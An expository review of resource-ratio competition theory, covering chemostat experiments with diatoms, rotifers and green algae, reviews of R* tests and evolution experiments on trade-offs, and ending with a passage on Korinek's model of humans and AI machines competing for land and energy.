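The prediction could easily have failed. If Cyclotella had released a substance that harmed Asterionella, for example, Cyclotella might have survived at ratios where the model had it dying out. Sommer concludes from the agreement between measurements and outcomes, in this and later experiments, that consumption of shared nutrients was the only interaction between the algae. That is a little stronger than the evidence allows, since a chemical effect too weak to change the outcome would have gone unnoticed. The predicted range of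 ratios for coexistence was wide, with its upper limit about fifteen times its lower one. A culture in the middle would have ended as predicted even if the measurements had been well off, so the cultures near the limits were a stricter test of the measurements.

Experiments with these two diatoms could not test the theory's account of priority effects, because the species' consumption vectors were in the order that allows coexistence. Asterionella's uptake of surplus phosphate might change that order. Tilman and Kilham found that Asterionella took up more surplus phosphate than Cyclotella did, by an amount that depended on Asterionella's growth rate, and phosphate is the nutrient that limits Cyclotella when the two coexist. Tilman later suggested that this kind of surplus uptake could exclude a competitor. But to reverse the order of the vectors, it would have to raise Asterionella's use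 of phosphate relative to silicate about fifteenfold.

### More species in lake water

Competition between two laboratory strains is much simpler than competition in a lake with dozens of species. In *Algal Nutrient Competition in Continuous Culture*, Sommer (1983) filled a 20-litre chemostat with water from Lake Constance and let its natural mixture of algae compete. He kept the phosphate supply constant and used six levels of silicate supply, with silicate-to-phosphate ratios from 4:1 to 80:1. He ran each ratio twice, choosing starting mixtures that differed as much as possible. He ended a run when the winner or winners made up at least 95% of the biomass and everything else had been declining for more than six days.

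Only two diatoms, *Asterionella* and *Synedra acus*, and two green algae, *Mougeotia thylespora* and *Koliella spiculiformis*, persisted in any of the cultures. Green algae don't need silicate, so only phosphate could limit them here. At a silicate-to-phosphate ratio of 4:1, there was too little silicate for the diatoms, and *Mougeotia* took over. At 80:1, about half the silicate remained unused, and *Synedra* outcompeted the other species for phosphate. At the ratios in between, the algae used more than 95% of both nutrients, and in most cases one diatom and one green alga coexisted. The diatom's share rose as silicate increased.

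At each ratio, both runs ended with the same species, even when the eventual winner was too rare to detect at the start. The starting mixture affected only how long this took. At 40:1, Asterionella and Koliella reached coexistence within three weeks when Asterionella made up 65% of the initial biomass, and after six weeks when it was initially undetectable.

Two results fitted the theory less well. At 30:1 three species seemed to coexist on two nutrients, which the theory rules out at equilibrium, though Sommer thought one diatom might have been excluding the other too slowly for him to notice. It is harder to explain why Synedra outcompeted Asterionella at the lower silicate levels and at the highest, while Asterionella did well at the intermediate ones. The loss rate was the same in every run, so the same diatom should win wherever silicate limits both. Sommer tentatively suggested that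 severe silicate shortage kills Asterionella cells. If so, its loss rate depends on the silicate level, whereas the model treats losses as fixed.

The 1986 review combines results from several laboratories and reports a pattern that helps explain why species sort along such a gradient. Of six diatom species with measured growth curves, all but *Tabellaria* ranked in exactly opposite orders for phosphate and silicate, so the best competitor for one nutrient was the worst for the other. With reversed rankings, each species can have a stretch of the gradient to itself or share one with a neighbour. In experiments with plankton from Lake Michigan and Lake Constance, diatoms replaced green algae at nearly the same ratio, although the temperatures and species differed.

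### Checking measured requirements against many competitors

The Lake Constance cultures tested the general pattern, but Sommer didn't have a full set of single-species measurements from which to predict their results. He came closer to Tilman's method with marine diatoms. For *Nitrate- and silicate-competition among antarctic phytoplankton* (Sommer 1986), he worked aboard the research ship *Polarstern* with Southern Ocean plankton that included more than 30 species of diatom. The diatoms competed for silicate and nitrate at about 0 °C for 27 or 36 days. He then measured the growth curves of five species that had done well and worked out what the diagram would have predicted.

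One case from his published numbers illustrates the method. At a dilution rate of 0.25 per day, the formula for R* gives *Thalassiosira subtilis* minimum requirements of 1.5 micromoles of nitrate and 9.5 of silicate per litre. *Nitzschia cylindrus* needs 3.1 of nitrate and 6.2 of silicate. The isoclines therefore cross at 3.1 of nitrate and 9.5 of silicate. Seawater with added nitrate supplied 11.3 of nitrate and 29.4 of silicate. With nitrate on the horizontal axis, the line from the crossing point to this supply point has a slope of about 2.4. That slope lies between the species' optimum silicate-to-nitrate ratios, 6.3 for *T. subtilis* and 2 for *N. cylindrus*, so the two should coexist, as they did.

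The table compares predictions and outcomes for two series of cultures, which began with very different mixtures and ended almost identically.

| Dilution per day | Silicate to nitrate | Predicted survivors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 425:1 | *Corethron criophilum* | as predicted |
| 0.1 | 14:1 | *Corethron* and *Thalassiosira* | as predicted |
| 0.1 | 2.6:1 | *Thalassiosira* and *N. cylindrus* | unclear |
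| 0.25 | 425:1 | *Corethron* | as predicted |
| 0.25 | 14:1 | *Thalassiosira* | *Thalassiosira* and *N. cylindrus* |
| 0.25 | 2.6:1 | *Thalassiosira* and *N. cylindrus* | as predicted |
| 0.5 | all three | none | one species persisted at 425:1 and one at 2.6:1, with little biomass |

The third row is unclear because both species coexisted according to the paper's results section, but only *N. cylindrus* persisted according to its discussion.

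Sommer calls the deviations minor and notes that the supply point in the fifth row lay close to the coexistence region. But his measurements imply that *N. cylindrus* needed 3.1 micromoles of nitrate at that dilution rate, and the water supplied only 2.1. It should have died out even without competitors, yet it held about a third of the biomass. Either the measured growth curve was inaccurate or the conditions differed from the model's. For instance, the cultures received fresh medium every 12 hours rather than continuously, which could have helped a species that grows fast when nutrients are briefly plentiful.

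This test was also weaker than Tilman's in one respect, because Sommer measured only species that had already succeeded in the mixed cultures. The growth curves could therefore be used to predict which of these five should survive at each ratio, but not whether these five should outcompete the rest of the original 30 or more.

### When the supply varies

All these cultures had a steady or nearly steady supply, but nutrients arrive irregularly in lakes. Tilman's theory predicts that under an irregular supply, more species should coexist than there are limiting nutrients, and the dominant species should be the same as under a constant supply with the same long-term average. Sommer tested these predictions on natural plankton by adding phosphate, or both phosphate and silicate, in weekly pulses. His 1986 review reports that more species did persist. The second prediction failed, because the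 change from green algae to diatoms happened at a clearly different silicate-to-phosphate ratio than under steady supply, and *Nitzschia acicularis*, which had played no part in the steady cultures, became a successful competitor.

He attributes the failure to storage. Algae can take in phosphate faster than they can divide, then keep growing on their reserves once the water is depleted. Their growth no longer depends only on the nutrient level in the water, so a single isocline can't describe the species. Tilman and Kilham's two growth models are interchangeable at steady state, but when nutrients arrive in pulses, only the model with internal stores can represent the cells' behavior.

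Sommer gives two further reasons not to predict the species in a lake directly from nutrient ratios. A chemostat removes every species at the same rate, whereas in a lake some species sink faster and animals eat some more than others. A lake also has layers that differ in light, temperature and nutrients, and algae that can swim between them never won in the stirred cultures.

The Lake Constance cultures also needed three to six weeks to settle, at a dilution rate similar to the rates at which the lake loses algae in summer. Sommer thought conditions in a mid-latitude lake would rarely stay the same for that long. He concluded that constant disturbance, which keeps plankton from reaching equilibrium, explains more of Hutchinson's paradox than coexistence at equilibrium does.

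In Tilman's 1977 paper, the model with the Monod curve accounted for almost 75% of the variation in the relative abundance of Asterionella and Cyclotella along a natural gradient of silicate and phosphate in Lake Michigan. This is a close match for a model fitted to laboratory cultures, but it is still a correlation, and deep mixing, cold water and low light can also favour diatoms. Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) also describe considerable debate among ecologists over how much depends on nutrient ratios and how much on the absolute amounts entering the water.

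## Two rotifers, and how often coexistence has been predicted correctly

A diatom needs phosphate and silicate separately, but an animal gets many nutrients together in its food, so one food can often replace another. In 1988 Karl Otto Rothhaupt tested the two-resource theory for such substitutable foods. He used two rotifers, *Brachionus rubens* and *Brachionus calyciflorus*, which are microscopic animals that live in open water and eat algae. Winfried Lampert, Wilfried Gabriel and Rothhaupt describe the experiment in *Verhandlungen der Deutschen Zoologischen Gesellschaft* (1992). They knew of no other experiment that had shown Tilman's models to work for animals.

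Rotifers suit the model because they have a simple life cycle and grow in vessels much like a chemostat. The two foods were the single-celled algae *Monoraphidium minutum* (about 3.5 micrometres across) and *Chlamydomonas sphaeroides* (about 12 micrometres across). In preliminary experiments, each rotifer grew equally fast on equal amounts of carbon from either alga, so the foods were substitutable.

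The rotifer *B. rubens* is best at collecting particles of about 5 micrometres, and *B. calyciflorus* is best at about 10. So at equal concentrations of the two algae, *B. rubens* ate more of the small alga and *B. calyciflorus* ate more of the large one.

### Isoclines and consumption vectors from feeding measurements

To find the isoclines, Rothhaupt needed each rotifer's growth rate at different food levels. As Rothhaupt (1990), in *Population growth rates of two closely related rotifer species*, reports, a modified Monod curve fitted the measurements well. The modification is a threshold S₀, the food level below which the rotifer doesn't grow at all. R* then becomes

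R* = S₀ + k·m / (F − m)

which is the earlier formula with the threshold added. Each rotifer's R* values for the two algae gave its straight isocline, and the two isoclines had different slopes and crossed. The consumption vectors came from the proportions in which each rotifer ate the two algae.

The same feeding preferences determine both the isoclines and the consumption vectors, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Let M and C be the levels of *Monoraphidium* and *Chlamydomonas*. Suppose that *B. rubens* eats 2M + C units of carbon per unit of time, that *B. calyciflorus* eats M + 2C, and that each needs 3 units to balance its losses. The isoclines are then 2M + C = 3 and M + 2C = 3, and they cross at (1, 1). At that point, *B. rubens* eats twice as much *Monoraphidium* as *Chlamydomonas*, and *B. calyciflorus* does the reverse, so their consumption vectors have slopes of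 1/2 and 2. With supply at (10, 10), the slope from the crossing point to the supply point is 1, which is between those two values, and both rotifers persist. With supply at (10, 3), the slope is 2/9, or about 0.22, which is below both values, and *B. rubens* wins.

In this example, each rotifer eats relatively more of the food that contributes more to its growth, as stable coexistence requires. If the isoclines cross, the consumption vectors are always in the right order, so a priority effect can't occur. Selective feeding also explains why the rotifers have a coexistence region instead of the thin line that Tilman found for unselective feeders.

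### Eleven correct predictions out of twelve

Rothhaupt supplied the algae in different proportions and ran the competition at two loss rates, 0.2 and 0.45 per day. For each of the 12 cases, the model predicted that *B. rubens* would win, *B. calyciflorus* would win, or both would persist. It was right in 11. In the remaining case it predicted coexistence, but *B. rubens* won. Picking outcomes at random would give about four correct predictions.

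Using two loss rates made the test harder, because the species with the lower R* at one loss rate may have the higher R* at another. Suppose one species has a maximum growth rate of 1 and a half-saturation level of 1, and a second has values of 2 and 3, with no threshold for either. At a loss rate of 0.2, their R* values are 0.25 and 0.33, so the first species wins on a single resource. At a loss rate of 0.8, the values are 4 and 2, so the second wins. A model that ranked the two rotifers the same way at every loss rate could therefore fail when the loss rate changed.

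In 1969 Udo Halbach let the same two rotifers compete, and *B. rubens* won every time when no predator was present. Halbach could not predict this result and only reported it afterwards. Lampert and colleagues point out that he had fed the rotifers only *Monoraphidium*, on which Rothhaupt's measurements predict that *B. rubens* will exclude *B. calyciflorus*.

### What the 2005 review counted

*A critical review of twenty years' use of the resource-ratio theory* (Miller et al., 2005) examined 1,333 papers that cite Tilman's 1980 article or his 1982 book. Only 26 studies tested the theory's predictions adequately. They contained 42 such tests, 31 of which supported the theory.

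| Prediction | Adequate tests | Tests in support |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant species changes with the resource ratio | 16 | 13 |
| Supply and consumption affect the outcome as the theory predicts | 8 | 7 |
| Coexistence requires a trade-off | 3 | 2 |

The second row pools the tests of supply and of consumption, because the review's text and table label them differently. Most of the remaining tests concerned the rule that the consumer with the lowest R* wins. By the review's count, eight papers supported that rule and five did not.

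About three in four predictions were correct, which is encouraging, but some were easier to meet than others. A prediction that the dominant species will change with the resource ratio can be correct even if the change happens at a different ratio than the theory predicts, as it did in Sommer's cultures with pulsed nutrients.

Predictions about supply and consumption matter more, because coexistence depends on both. Seven successes out of eight is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the tests had been chosen at random, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little under half to nearly 100%. The tests weren't chosen at random, because researchers pick organisms they can grow and measure.

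The low number of adequate studies doesn't mean that most attempts to test the theory failed, because many papers cite a theory without testing it. The search also missed any experiment whose report did not cite Tilman's 1980 or 1982 work, including his own 1977 diatom experiment.

### The dispute over R*

In *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?*, Wilson and colleagues (2007) disputed the count of eight papers for the R\* rule and five against. They re-examined all 13 and judged that 12 supported the rule and one did not meet the conditions for a proper test. They added that many more experiments on microbes and aquatic life are consistent with the rule. If each paper counts as one test, their corrections would raise the overall tally from 31 of 42 to 35 of 41.

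Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, replied that their review had also found that most well-conducted experiments supported the theory. They were concerned that researchers had tested little of the theory and had particularly neglected its predictions about supply and consumption. The two groups therefore disagreed less than their titles suggest, since the evidence for R* can be strong even if the evidence for the rest of the diagram is thin.

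Wilson and colleagues limited their claim to bacteria, phytoplankton and zooplankton. Larger animals are harder to test because their populations take a long time to reach equilibrium. Murrell and Juliano (2012), in *Competitive Abilities in Experimental Microcosms Are Accurately Predicted by a Demographic Index*, avoided this problem in mosquitoes. They raised groups of three species from egg to adult on different amounts of dead plant and animal matter and estimated how fast each population would grow. From these growth rates they calculated a substitute for R*, which accurately predicted the species' competitive abilities. This extends the evidence to insects, but again only for competition for one resource.

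### Twelve algae in 960 communities

In *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, Zhang and Becks (2025) measured the nutrient requirements and consumption of 12 species of freshwater green algae. They grew each species alone for four days at 12 concentrations each of nitrate, ammonium and phosphorus, keeping the other nutrients plentiful. With two replicates, this took 864 cultures.

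They inferred consumption from changes in growth. If an alga starts with 10 micromoles of nitrate per litre and its growth later slows to its initial rate at 4 micromoles, it must have used about 6 micromoles. Direct measurements of nitrate and phosphorus in a separate assay confirmed that the method worked.

Zhang and Becks then mixed two, three, four or six species in equal proportions and followed the 960 resulting communities for 12 days. In half of them, the algae competed for nitrate and phosphorus, which are essential resources. In the other half, they competed for nitrate and ammonium, two sources of nitrogen that the model treated as perfectly substitutable. The researchers replaced a third of each culture with fresh medium every two days, starting on the fourth day. Eight of the 12 combinations of nutrient levels had not appeared in the single-species experiment.

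They scored each prediction by how much the predicted and observed shares of the species overlapped. If the model predicts shares of 70% and 30% and the actual shares are 60% and 40%, the overlap is 60% plus 30%, or 90%. The mean score was 83.4%, compared with 53.5% when the species' shares were randomly shuffled within each community.

These figures measure similarity, so 83.4% is not the share of communities in which the model predicted the right survivors. Shuffling is also an easy benchmark to beat, because the model started from each species' measured abundance on the first day. Predicting no change from these initial shares would have been a harder benchmark.

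The model did about as well at the new nutrient combinations as at those already measured. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), but a real one remains possible. The mean score was above 74% for every number of species, though it was lower with six than with two. Zhang and Becks suggest that some communities had more than one stable state, and that replacing part of the medium could push a community from one to another.

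This method requires growing each species only by itself, so the work increases in proportion to the number of species. Twelve species require 12 sets of cultures, whereas the Lotka–Volterra approach, without shortcuts, requires growing every possible combination of them, or 4,095 communities.

### How often pairs meet the conditions for coexistence

Zhang and Becks also used the measurements to ask how many of the 66 possible pairs could coexist stably at some supply point.

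| | Nitrate and phosphorus | Nitrate and ammonium |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66 | 66 |
| Pairs whose isoclines cross | 20 | 25 |
| Pairs whose isoclines cross and whose consumption allows stable coexistence | 8 | 15 |

Only about 12% of pairs could coexist on the essential resources and 23% on the substitutable ones, and even these would need a suitable supply of both resources. Most pairs could not coexist because one species had the lower requirement for both resources.

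The drop from 20 pairs to 8 shows that minimum requirements can't stand in for measurements of consumption. If algae consumed essential nutrients in the ratio of their minimum requirements, as the prediction for Asterionella and Cyclotella assumed, all 20 pairs with crossing isoclines would also have met the consumption condition, but 12 did not. The theory predicts priority effects for those 12 pairs when the supply point lies between their consumption vectors.

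Zhang and Becks attribute the difference between the two kinds of resource to how consumption relates to growth. An alga often takes up less of whichever essential nutrient supports slower growth. Because that nutrient is the one limiting the alga, this pattern works against stable coexistence. With substitutable resources, the one a consumer eats more of usually contributes more to its growth, as with the rotifers and their preferred algae. In simulations with randomly chosen traits, about 80% of pairs with crossing isoclines met the consumption condition when resources were substitutable, compared with about 20% when they were essential.

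However, the 12-day experiment was too short to show which species would eventually die out. Zhang and Becks tested the predicted shares directly, whereas the figures of 12% and 23% are calculations from the fitted model. They compared diversity at the end of the experiment instead, and found that it increased more with the initial number of species when the resources were substitutable. The effect of resource type was weaker than in the simulations, possibly because algae store phosphorus, or because they may prefer ammonium to nitrate, which takes more energy to use.

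### Evidence outside controlled cultures

The theory's predictions follow mathematically from its assumptions. Experiments justify considerable confidence in these predictions for small, fast-growing organisms in well-mixed cultures, provided that researchers have measured the organisms' requirements and consumption and know which two resources are limiting. They justify much less confidence for open systems such as lakes and grasslands, mainly because few researchers have tested the theory there. Only four of the 42 adequate tests in the 2005 review were field experiments.

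Gallego and Narwani (2022), in *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, describe the same gap. Of 25 phytoplankton studies in Wilson and colleagues' evaluation, 23 strongly supported the theory, but much less is known about natural communities under variable conditions. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, report that nobody has yet done a meta-analysis of coexistence across different kinds of ecosystem. They attribute this partly to competing definitions of coexistence and partly to how much data the methods need.

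In the field, limiting factors can be hard to identify. Clark and colleagues recall a warning about this from the ecologist Simon Levin. He proved in 1970 that, for a large class of models, the number of species coexisting at a stable equilibrium can't exceed the number of limiting factors. These factors can include predators and differences between places as well as resources, and in nature many of them vary together. Rothhaupt avoided the problem by choosing the resources and keeping everything else favourable, as did Zhang and Becks.

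In an experiment with North Sea plankton, Burson and colleagues (2019) found that a tiny cyanobacterium, *Cyanobium*, won when nitrogen was limiting, as expected from its lower nitrogen requirement. When phosphorus was limiting, it coexisted with the alga *Nannochloropsis*. The two had nearly identical phosphorus requirements, so any mixture of them should have been able to persist, with the proportions drifting at random. Instead, they settled into stable coexistence whatever the starting proportions, so some unidentified factor other than their phosphorus requirements must have been stabilising the mixture.

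The diagram can include predation in a population's losses, but in a lake those losses depend on which predators are present. Lampert and colleagues describe how fish favour large water fleas, while larvae of the midge *Chaoborus* catch mostly medium-sized ones. Some water fleas grow protective spines or helmets when they detect a chemical that the larvae release. A competitor with the lower R* in a predator-free vessel could therefore have the higher R* in the lake.

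Even in the laboratory, a species' resource requirements may change as it evolves. Zhang and Becks started each species from a single colony to limit the effect of evolution on their results, so their accuracy over 12 days doesn't show how long measured requirements remain valid for a population that can evolve.

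## Algae that evolved lower requirements without a trade-off

Consumers A and B could coexist only because each had the lower requirement for a different resource, so B would die out if A evolved the lower requirement for both. Lasting coexistence therefore seems to depend on something that prevents a species from getting better at obtaining every resource. The usual explanation is a trade-off, in which getting better at obtaining one resource means getting worse at obtaining another.

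### Why a cost seems likely

A cell has limited material and energy, so using more for one task leaves less for others. In algae, the proteins that take up nutrients and the chloroplasts that capture light are rich in nitrogen, while ribosomes, which assemble proteins, are rich in phosphorus. A cell that builds more uptake proteins to live on scarce phosphorus therefore needs more nitrogen. In *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* (2020), Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues add that no organism performs every function best, which implies that some limits exist.

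Comparisons between species also suggest that lowering the requirement for one resource raises the requirement for another. Among phytoplankton, ecologists have found trade-offs between nitrogen and phosphorus, iron and light, and light and nitrogen. But competition could produce the same pattern even if the two requirements varied independently from species to species. Any species that needed more of both resources than a competitor would die out, and the remaining species would show a trade-off.

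There are also reasons to doubt that a trade-off is necessary. Much of an alga's metabolism is shared, so making one step more efficient can reduce its need for several resources at once. This may apply to light and nitrogen, because chloroplasts contain so much nitrogen. A population might also enlarge its overall budget and use the gain for both resources. A mutation that helps with one scarce resource may also have no effect on the others.

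### Seven environments for one alga

Bernhardt and colleagues looked for a trade-off by letting a single-celled green alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, evolve under different shortages. They started with five populations of one laboratory strain. Four had each grown from a single cell, and the fifth was the genetically mixed original. All the cells had the same mating type, so they couldn't reproduce sexually, and the four single-cell populations could adapt only through new mutations.

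Bernhardt and colleagues grew each population in seven small chemostats, each with different conditions. The control medium contained 1,000 micromoles of nitrogen and 50 of phosphorus per litre. One treatment cut nitrogen to 10, another cut phosphorus to 0.5, and a third reduced light to about a twentieth of the control level. The other three used salty medium, medium in which seven other algae had already grown, and a combination of the two. The shortages and salt stress worsened each month. The experiment lasted 285 days, or about 285 generations, and 32 of the 35 cultures stayed uncontaminated.

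The researchers then grew ancestors and descendants under identical conditions, so that any differences between them would be inherited. They measured growth over three days at ten levels each of nitrogen, phosphorus and light, fitted a Monod curve, and calculated R* at the chemostats' loss rate of 0.56 per day. The lowest phosphorus level tested was 0.5 micromoles per litre. Populations that had survived on that supply presumably had an R* below it, so their R* estimates depend on extrapolating the fitted curve below the tested range.

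The table covers the populations that evolved under each shortage and gives the change in their requirement for the scarce resource.

| Scarce resource | Requirement fell | No clear change | Requirement rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus | 5 populations, by 43% to 85% | none | none |
| Nitrogen | 2 populations, by 14% and 34% | 2 populations | 1 population, by 47% |
| Light | none | 3 populations | 2 populations, by 12% and 28% |

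Only the phosphorus result is consistent. The response to nitrogen was weaker, even though the treatments cut nitrogen and phosphorus equally, by a factor of 100. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that the ancestors' requirements for nitrogen and light may already have been close to the lowest possible.

They found no sign that improving one ability made another worse. Across all the populations, those that competed better for nitrogen tended to compete better for phosphorus too. Changes in the requirements for different resources either went in the same direction or had no significant relationship. Shared metabolism could explain this. In *Proteome evolution under non-substitutable resource limitation*, Tamminen and colleagues (2018) studied the proteins of the same alga under the same kinds of shortage and found that different shortages led to similar changes in its core metabolism.

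The experiment did show a different trade-off, in which populations with a lower R* for a resource tended to grow more slowly when that resource was plentiful. Ecologists call this a gleaner–opportunist trade-off. The relationship was weak, accounting for 30% of the variation for nitrogen and little more than 10% for phosphorus and light. R* and the growth rate also come from the same fitted curve, so they aren't independent. This trade-off can help consumers coexist when supply fluctuates, but not under a steady supply of a single resource.

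### What the changes would do to competition

Improvement without a trade-off doesn't necessarily end coexistence. In the worked example, A needs (1, 3), B needs (3, 1) and the supply point is (10, 10). If A's requirement for resource 2 fell by 43%, the smallest of the phosphorus declines, it would be about 1.71. The isoclines would still cross, and the populations would change from 2.33 each to 3.19 for A and 1.90 for B. A fall of 85% would bring the requirement to 0.45, and A would exclude B unless B improved as well.

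Two populations can develop a requirement trade-off while both are improving. Suppose both start with requirements of (4, 4), and one evolves to (2, 3) while the other evolves to (3, 2). Their isoclines now cross, although each population needs less of both resources than before. A requirement trade-off between two consumers therefore doesn't show that improving on one resource has limited how far either could improve on the other.

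Bernhardt and colleagues used the measured requirements and consumption of nitrogen and phosphorus to predict the outcome for each pair of populations.

| Predicted outcome | Ancestors (10 pairs) | After evolution (698 pairs) | Evolved in the same environment (59 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive exclusion | 50% | 52% | 47.5% |
| Priority effect | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Stable coexistence | 10% | 28% | 32% |

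Stable coexistence appears to have become more common, and most of the corresponding decline was in priority effects. But the paper doesn't report how many individual pairs switched from one outcome to another, and the starting figure of 10% is one pair out of ten. The total of 698 is also puzzling, because 32 evolved populations form only 496 different pairs, or 666 if the five ancestors are included. The figures are better evidence that evolution can change an outcome than that it generally favours coexistence. In one case, two descendants of the same ancestor, one from low light and one from salty medium, were predicted to coexist with each other but not with their ancestor. All these outcomes are predictions, since the researchers didn't grow the populations together.

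Populations from the same environment were about as likely to coexist as populations from different environments, although the researchers had expected different environments to make coexistence more likely. They suggest small differences in how far each requirement fell may be enough to make isoclines cross.

The algae's consumption of nutrients also evolved, in a direction that could make coexistence harder. All the populations that evolved under nitrogen shortage ended up with a higher ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in their cells, and four of the five that evolved under phosphorus shortage ended up with a lower one. Suppose a population adapted to scarce phosphorus competes with one adapted to scarce nitrogen, and each has the lower requirement for the nutrient it was short of. Nitrogen then limits the first population, but that population has shifted its consumption towards phosphorus,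 which limits the second. A large enough shift would produce a priority effect.

### How close the algae were to their limits

The experiment may have missed some trade-offs. It was short by evolutionary standards; Bernhardt and colleagues note that fitness can keep rising for tens of thousands of generations. They measured requirements only at the end, so they couldn't tell whether trade-offs were beginning to appear. All the populations came from one species, so the experiment provides little evidence about differences between species. The algae might also have lost resistance to grazers or disease, which the researchers didn't measure and which would matter only outside the vessel.

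How much room for improvement the ancestors had also matters. The review *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* describes the limit as a Pareto front, a boundary at which one trait can improve only if another worsens. A cell far from the front can improve both. In an invented example, suppose the product of a cell's two requirements can't fall below 4. A population at (4, 4) can evolve to (2, 2), lowering both requirements. From there, it can halve its first requirement to 1 only if the second doubles to 4.

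The ancestors had spent months in rich medium with 100 times as much phosphorus as the phosphorus-limited cultures later received. They were probably far from the front for phosphorus, so we can't infer from their improvement whether they would face a trade-off nearer to it.

Even a real trade-off may apply to only one way of building an organism. *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off* describes an experiment in which evolving microbes first became better at moving towards chemical signals while their growth slowed. In the eighth week, their growth increased sharply with no loss of that ability. Any cell still has a strict budget of atoms, because a phosphorus atom in one molecule can't be used in another at the same time, but that budget doesn't determine how much growth the cell gets from each atom.

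Tilman has argued that trade-offs can constrain even species that evolved separately for a long time. *Diversification, biotic interchange, and the universal trade-off hypothesis* (2011) draws on fossils of molluscs, mammals, trees and other groups that came into contact after their regions had been isolated from each other. If evolution in one region had produced improvements without trade-offs, its species should have displaced similar species from the other. Instead, similar species from the two regions nearly always coexisted for a million years or more. This evidence is indirect, because predators or differences between habitats could also have kept both alive, but it covers a timescale that no laboratory experiment can reach.

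### Later evidence from lakes and mixed cultures

In *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, Gallego and Narwani looked for trade-offs in more natural conditions. They kept lake plankton in outdoor tubs for ten weeks with either a balanced supply of resources or a shortage of nitrogen, phosphorus or light. They then measured the resource requirements of 21 strains from seven species and again found no trade-off. Strains that needed less phosphorus also tended to need less light. One green alga, *Desmodesmus armatus*, had low requirements for all three resources and came to dominate every treatment except low light.

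*Desmodesmus* evolved differently from *Chlamydomonas*. Its requirements for nitrogen and light fell when those resources were scarce, but its phosphorus requirement rose when phosphorus was scarce. Gallego and Narwani think selection favoured larger cells that store phosphorus, and a Monod curve doesn't represent storage. They didn't have replicate strains from each treatment, so this comparison is less secure than the one in *Chlamydomonas*.

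The main contrary evidence comes from Lake Constance, where phosphorus rose and then fell about tenfold between 1966 and 2007. Pranger, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a Resource Acquisition Trade‐off at the Community Scale*, compared how well the lake's algae grow on scarce phosphate and in dim light. Across all the species, the trade-off was barely visible, with one ability accounting for only 5.8% of the variation in the other. In yearly averages weighted by species' abundance, it accounted for 83%.

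Pranger and colleagues explain that species good at obtaining phosphate did well in years when it was scarce, while species good at using dim light did well when phosphate was plentiful. Changes in abundance can thus produce a strong trade-off in the community even if the physical trade-off within each species is weak. The 83% comes from averages that hide differences between species, and many of the trait values were estimated from related species. Still, the large shift in species would be hard to explain if one alga in the lake were best at both.

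When resources are essential, competitors that evolve together may become more alike rather than divide the resources between them. In the worked example, both resources settle at 3, and resource 2 limits A. A mutant of A that needs less of resource 2 would spread even if its requirement for resource 1 rose from 1 to 2, because that is still below the available level of 3. By the same reasoning, selection would make B more like A. Similarly, the model in *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities* allows evolutionarily stable coexistence in a uniform environment only if the resources are sufficiently substitutable and the trade-off favours specialists.

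Briddon, Menéndez García and Ghedini (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence*, tested what happens when marine algae evolve together. They kept different species in separate permeable bags in the same beaker, so the species shared nutrients without mixing. Other beakers held only one species each. After four and a half months, they grew mixtures of three species in flasks for 20 days, combining species that had all evolved together or all evolved alone. *Amphidinium carterae* dominated both kinds of mixture, but the mixture became uneven faster when the species had evolved together.

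All three species had become better at coping with crowding by their own kind, and Briddon and colleagues think *Amphidinium* may have improved the most. They didn't measure R*, so the experiment can't show whether the species' requirements converged. A fourth species had died out in the shared beakers before the final test.

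## Food for humans, electricity for machines: Korinek's economic model

Algae in a flask compete because they take the same nutrients from the same water. People need food and water, while AI systems need electricity and chips. In the economist Anton Korinek's model, humans and AI systems can still compete, because food and electricity both take land and energy to produce.

The model builds on Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory of population. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a Malthusian economy in which land was fixed, so each extra worker added less output than the one before. The population grew until one more worker produced only enough to live on. In the industrial age, machines accumulated faster than people, so labour became scarce and wages rose. Korinek's model covers the case in which machines supply labour too. Labour is then no longer scarce, and land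 or energy sets the limit again.

### Treating humans and machines alike

Economists usually treat humans as agents who consume and work, and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both in the same terms. Each absorbs resources, supplies labour and changes in number according to

N′ = G(x)·N

where N is the population in this period, N′ is the population in the next, and x is the amount of resources each member absorbs. The value of x at which G equals 1 is the subsistence level, s. It resembles R*, except that it measures what each member receives, whereas R* measures what remains in the environment. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, "but the basic economic function is the same."

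The model requires only that the number of machines depend on the resources used to build and run them. The machines don't have to be conscious or want anything. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, sorts US spending from mid-2018 on this basis. He counts $13.9 trillion of consumption as human absorption, $3.6 trillion of investment as machine absorption, and $3.5 trillion of government spending as shared. The division is rough because, for example, investment includes houses, and firms record much of their spending on AI as running costs.

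### The absorption frontier in numbers

In the simplest version, there is a single good, which maintains both humans and machines. Output is

Y = T^α · (A_h·H + A_m·M)^(1−α)

H and M are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. T is a factor that nobody can make more of, such as land, and α is the share of output that goes to its owners in a competitive market. Machines can do all the work that humans do, so the two kinds of labour simply add up. Both populations hold steady when output just covers everyone's subsistence:

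s_h·H + s_m·M = Y

The absorption frontier is the line through all the combinations of H and M that satisfy this equation.

As an invented example, suppose T is 100, α is 1/2, and the subsistence levels and human productivity are all 1. Output is then 10 times the square root of H + A_m·M. Without machines, the land supports 100 humans, who together produce and consume 100 units.

If a machine is exactly as productive as a person, the frontier is H + M = 100. Each machine takes the place of one human. Korinek calls this competition over resources, and it continues even when machines are somewhat more productive than people. The first machine added to 100 humans raises output by only half its productivity, because the land is already crowded with labour. It absorbs 1 unit, so it leaves something over for humans only if its productivity exceeds 2. In general, machines can raise the number of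 humans that the economy supports if

(1 − α)·A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h

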